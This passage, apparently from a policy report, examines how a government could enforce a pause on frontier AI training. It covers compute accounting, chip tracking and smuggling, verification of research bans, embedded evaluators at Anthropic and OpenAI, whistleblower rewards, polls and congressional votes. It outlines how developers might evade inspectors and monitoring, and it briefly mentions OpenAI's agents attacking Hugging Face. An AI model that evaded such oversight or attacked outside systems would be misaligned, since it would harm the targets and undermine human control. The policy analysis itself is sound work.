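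The sealed supervisor could be more selective. As a model passed from chip to chip during training, each supervisor would attach a receipt for the computation done so far, and the receipts would add up to a total for the finished model. Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that researchers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, and Scher's 2026 work still lists checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research.

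The proposed tracking is more conventional. Regulators would keep a register of chips, record each change of owner, and require cloud companies to check the identity and purpose of anyone renting large amounts of compute. A developer could not prevent this by refusing to cooperate, because chip manufacturers and cloud companies would supply the information. Tracking would show which companies could carry out a forbidden run, but not whether one had started.

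### Testing what known chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors allowed into data centres could start counting chips immediately, and could install cameras to make sure none were removed. To show that the chips were not training a forbidden model, a data centre's operator could record every job they ran and prove that those jobs left too little chip time for a violation.

Larch's 100,000 chips provide 18.2 million chip-days over a six-month pause. A run of 10^26 operations needs 2.9 million of them, or 16%. If Larch can prove how it used more than 84% of its chip-days, it cannot have completed a forbidden run with the rest. With a limit of 10^24 operations, it would have to account for more than 99.8%. Inspectors would need to add some margin to these percentages, because a cheating company might run its chips above the 40% efficiency assumed here.

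They would also need to check that the account was true. They could rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on a computer they trusted and compare the results, but this requires access to the company's code and data. Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably distinguish training from other work if the operator tried to disguise it, though temporary access to the code would help.

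They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A data centre might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that trained models with about a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed, so this method may not last.

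*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If fully developed, each layer could detect a violation on its own, so a company would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

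Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the hardware layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The human layers could start with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Both papers mostly consider a government trying to deceive another government. Checking a domestic company should be easier. An American agency could get a warrant to search Larch's offices, and would not need a computer that the American and Chinese governments both trusted. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and the agency could adopt the same practice. If a pause law made refusal an offence, Larch would break it by keeping inspectors out, and the agency would not have to prove what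 was happening inside.

### The record of chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules, and its record gives some idea of how well a government can keep track of chips after they are sold.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone knew about the trade. Even the median is more chips than Larch uses, although smuggled chips go to many buyers and would be hard to assemble into one large site.

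Prosecutors have caught a small part of it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. The previous month, prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that had sent 400 older A100 chips to China.

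Established firms that sold related products have received the largest penalties. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The bureau estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's condition, a penalty of that size deters a company that thinks it is more than 50% likely to have to pay. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

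A reseller that can close one company and open another has much less reason to expect a penalty. The bureau also had few people to look for such resellers. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

This record is a poor guide to whether Larch could hide 100,000 chips in one American data centre, but it is more relevant to a treaty, or to a long pause during which companies moved chips abroad. One remedy is for chips to report their location by exchanging signals with servers at known positions, because the time a signal takes limits how far away the chip can be. This would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Zvi reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips.

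### Checking a ban on research

Plan S would back up its cap on compute with a ban on some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check such a ban. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. Their doubts about verification carry some weight because they would like it to work.

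The main problem is that useful research can require very few chips. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight chips fit in one server, and he knows of no way to find every such machine. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. It would also need rare expertise. Scher thinks the people who can advance frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

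He lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for preventing dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is having national leaders announce that they will not tolerate violations.

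For secret projects, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective methods, and both already exist and don't need the company's consent. For known companies, he prefers software that reads their code, monitors the work they give to AI models, and alerts a human only when something looks forbidden. Companies already use AI to search code for faults, but an inspector would also need to know that the company had submitted everything, and an unwilling company would try to hide some of it.

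He also recommends checking the training code run on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret group might invent a better method on eight chips, but it could not use that method in a large monitored data centre without revealing it. The review would not stop the original research, but it could make the results much less useful.

Several other ideas would do little against a determined company. Employees could sign statements that no banned research was under way, but Scher expects a competent adversary to get around this. Having researchers register their plans in advance would mainly prevent accidental breaches. He also suggests developing better lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown current polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

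Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, obedience to the law and the loss of investment would stop most of the research, and inspectors would have to search for the small amount that remained.

### What embedded evaluators may see

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Embedded evaluators would do a similar job at an AI company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports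 that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

METR's staff cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. None of the redaction categories obviously includes the fact that a training run is under way, so if Anthropic secretly broke a pause, METR could probably publish that fact.

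METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. For the review, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so it evidently tolerated the criticism, but the criticism did not require it to stop anything.

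Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic will also pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should serve as its evaluator.

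OpenAI allowed less in its first trial, in July and August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and both researchers had an escort on site. OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed new agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months.

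In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about a forbidden training run, but OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo could not establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

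The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company can also use secrecy as an excuse to restrict an awkward investigation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

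Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes the comparison with bank supervisors in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. This is a strong objection to relying on METR to find every danger, but a weaker one for a pause, because looking for a large training run is a much narrower task.

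The legal difference between bank examiners and METR matters more. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A bank cannot choose its examiners or end their access, and they report to an agency that can order it to change. METR needs a company's invitation and can only publish its findings. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that companies in an earlier METR exercise could redact findings and withdraw.

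However, a legal right of access does not guarantee that regulators will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. A Federal Reserve review concluded that the supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An evaluator who discovered a forbidden training run would still need someone to order a halt within days.

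### Paying people to report

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and an unwilling company cannot easily prevent it. An employee can report a training run that inspectors have no reason to suspect. But Volkswagen's engineers kept quiet for years, so a government would be unwise to rely on someone coming forward. Employees of an AI company may also own shares in it that would lose much of their value if they reported a violation.

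A reward could offset that loss. Scher points to the programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs under the Dodd-Frank Act. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. They can report anonymously, and the law protects them from retaliation.

The same percentages would work well only with a large fine. A $2 billion penalty would produce a reward of $200 million to $600 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of its frontier AI law would produce at most $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year.

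California's law protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. An older state law protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected breach of a statute, so it would presumably cover an engineer who reported a forbidden run. Neither law provides a reward, but an employee of a listed company such as Anthropic might qualify for one from the SEC if the company had also deceived its shareholders about the run.

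Whistleblowers are most useful when the rule is clear. Under a total halt, an engineer can easily tell whether her company is training a large model. If safety research were exempt, she would find it harder to know whether an experiment qualified, and she might hesitate to risk her career over a disputed definition.

### How these levers could weaken

Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of dangerous models. He considers another six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips, and four reversible, including companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections.

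Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly through smuggling and legal sales. Even if inspectors watched 95% of the world's chips, a pause could fail if the other 5% were enough for a dangerous training run and somebody could bring them together. Better methods of training across distant sites would make that easier. Barnett suggests encouraging small customers to rent compute from large data centres instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips where inspectors could find them.

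The efficiency of training matters even more, and the estimates of it vary enormously. Barnett cites figures for how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same capability, ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose that a model takes 100,000 H100s 29 days to train now. The number needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall as follows:

| Time from now | If efficiency improves 3 times a year | If efficiency improves 60 times a year |
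|---|---|---|
| Six months | 58,000 chips | 13,000 chips |
| One year | 33,000 chips | 1,700 chips |
| Two years | 11,000 chips | 28 chips |

At the lower rate, a fixed compute limit would still be useful after two years, because an inspector can find a site with 11,000 chips. At the higher rate, it would be useless well before then. A six-month pause could work at either rate, since even 13,000 chips need a large building, but the limit would have to fall during the pause to keep excluding the models it excluded at the start. Barnett thinks governments would probably also need to restrict research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

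Stopping a model before it is finished is also much easier than controlling it afterwards. A model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy. If such a model could automate AI research, inspectors would have to look for small groups of chips running it as well as large groups training its successor.

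Barnett's evidence that these trends exist is stronger than his evidence about when they would make a pause unenforceable. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could produce a dangerous successor on its own. His ratings of what can be reversed are also judgements, not measurements. He recommends acting early because governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. The steps he proposes now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, would not stop any training. But a government would need most of them before it could enforce a long pause on an unwilling company.

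## Surveys and political record: whether a government would enforce a pause

To enforce a pause, a government must be willing to stop a forbidden training run as well as able to find it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but President Trump opposes a slowdown, and until January 2029 his administration would be responsible for enforcing any federal pause.

### What Americans tell pollsters

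In September 2026, some weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, six polling organisations asked Americans about the pace of AI. Support for stopping development ranged from 30% to 68%, mainly, it seems, because the questions differed.

The highest figure, 68% support, comes from Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, which asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator existed to set safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63% of Republicans supported it. The poll asked about the bill by itself, a format that tends to produce agreement.

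In a poll for Politico, the London firm Public First made people choose between two answers. The first, as Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) paraphrases it, was that AI was already advanced enough and further progress should pause. The second was that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% of Americans chose the pause. Support was similar in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain.

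When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that very few people would stop AI completely. So some of the 48% who preferred a pause to carrying on in Public First's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option. By contrast, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

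Majorities also favored slower AI development when asked only about speed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of respondents told Ipsos a slowdown would be a good thing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought development was too fast.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
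|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress (progressive) | Early September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause work on more powerful AI, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow down; very few would stop it |
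| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Stop, slow down, or one of two other answers? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

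None of these questions mentioned fining a company, cutting off its power, or extending a halt. Answers about foreign competition also depend on the wording. Ipsos found that 73% cared more about developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% cared more about staying ahead of the rest of the world. But most people YouGov surveyed thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

Public concern about AI doesn't seem to be a brief reaction to the summer's events. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the vote in November. Officials can fairly safely ignore this concern because it decides few votes.

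Whoever enforced a pause would also start with little public trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 67% disapproval of Trump's handling of AI, and Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job. A company that defied the order could expect even less sympathy, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

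### A president opposed to slowing down

Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". After meeting technology executives in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

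He was referring to the White House Accord of 29 September, which has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it might damage its reputation but would not break the law unless it also misled the public about what it was doing. The Accord doesn't ask anyone to stop or slow down, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence of how the companies would treat a pause.

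The administration is willing to restrict AI for other reasons. It forced Fable 5 off the market in June about a day after hearing of a fault. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The administration can act quickly when it sees a threat to national security, but Trump doesn't regard frontier training by American companies as one. Wiblin guesses that changing his mind would take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

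A mutual pause would answer Trump's objection about China, but it would need Beijing's agreement. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's reaction in July to three proposed American chip controls. Those controls were aimed at China, so the reaction is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to a proposal for equal limits on both countries. Wiblin thinks tighter chip controls would strengthen America's position in treaty talks. But they could also convince Beijing that Washington mainly wants to hold China back, which would make an American proposal for a joint pause less believable.

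European leaders have been more sympathetic. Irtafax reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supported a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and announced talks with leading laboratories. But the Commission has no power to halt training.

### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress begins in January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) forecast that they would have more than 250 of the 435 House seats. These majorities are large enough to pass a bill, but senators can block most bills unless 60 of them vote to end debate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

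| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 250 | About 40 |

Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Republican senators and more than a fifth of House Republicans to vote against their own president. Wiblin, who wants a slowdown, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. But he doubts that two-thirds of Congress would support rules strong enough to slow the race. He thinks narrower measures are more likely to pass, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

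A bill to slow AI would also compete with other bills for Congress's time. According to Head Topics' *Democratic sweep of competitive Senate elections caps off national rebuke of GOP*, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, wants to focus on the cost of living and corruption. Kasanmascheff reports that Democratic senators are still debating whether a new committee should help write AI legislation. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards and, in a revised draft, generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Its support from both parties makes it more promising than Sanders and Casar's bill, but it is much milder.

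### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress can make a veto less likely by attaching a measure to a bill the president needs. Supporters of chip controls have used this method with the annual defence bill, and they want to add three measures to it. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or monitor exported AI chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

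The defence bill the House first passed had no comparable provisions. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing anonymous sources, that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to put all three measures in the final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign it because he wants more defence spending.

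A year earlier, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. The Republican senator who sponsored the act says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Nvidia has since lost much of its support in Washington because of a scandal involving its chief executive and questions about its compliance with export rules.

Congress can evidently overcome a very powerful company, but a pause would be harder to pass this way. Eastland notes that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, and that Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue there. Under a pause, the president would give up much more of what he wants, and the companies would lose far more business.

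An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, when the bill was close to passing, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips' location for American government audits. A developer that calls a pause impractical might likewise find it practical once a law requiring one looked certain to pass.

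### Companies on both sides

Anthropic and OpenAI both support the three chip measures, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They give up little by doing so, because the measures would hurt their Chinese competitors and might leave more chips for American buyers. Their calls in November for limits on frontier development are better evidence that they would comply willingly, since those limits would apply to them.

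The industry has funded political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and is unrelated to the polling firm. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's November essay in favour of limits. His two positions are compatible if he wants national rules instead of state ones, but legislators could reasonably ask what kind of national rules he would fund a campaign to defend.

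Critics also accuse large AI companies of seeking rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025, claiming it was using fear to get the rules it wanted. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

The charge fits some proposals better than others. Audits and licences have fixed costs that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A pause on the largest training runs would leave small developers free to work and give them time to catch up. But it would also tend to preserve the order among the leading companies, which would benefit whichever company was ahead when the pause began. Tyler's findings on fairness suggest that the others would probably feel less obliged to obey the rule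 if they believed the leader had designed it to keep its lead.

### When the law starts to cost money

Polls and votes show whether a pause law could pass, but they measure support before anyone has felt its effects. Once the halt began, people would notice delayed products and falling share prices, but they would not see any disaster it prevented. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Some people in the first group would presumably miss the better models that a pause delayed. But about two-thirds opposed building new data centres, so many voters might welcome a fall in construction, though investors and building firms would not.

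A law passed over Trump's veto would also be weak because he would be responsible for enforcing it, and he had already declined to enforce the TikTok law. Wiblin suggests several ways for Congress to put pressure on an unwilling administration. The Senate could reject nominees for AI-related posts, and either chamber could make company staff testify under oath about which models they were training and how much compute they were using. Congress could also fund CAISI properly through a bill that Trump needed to sign.

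A congressional hearing could expose a forbidden training run, but only a court or an official with authority over the developer could order it stopped that day. Wiblin wants California to act until Congress can. The state's attorney general has already sued OpenAI without waiting for federal action, and a state pause law would give him a more specific rule to enforce.
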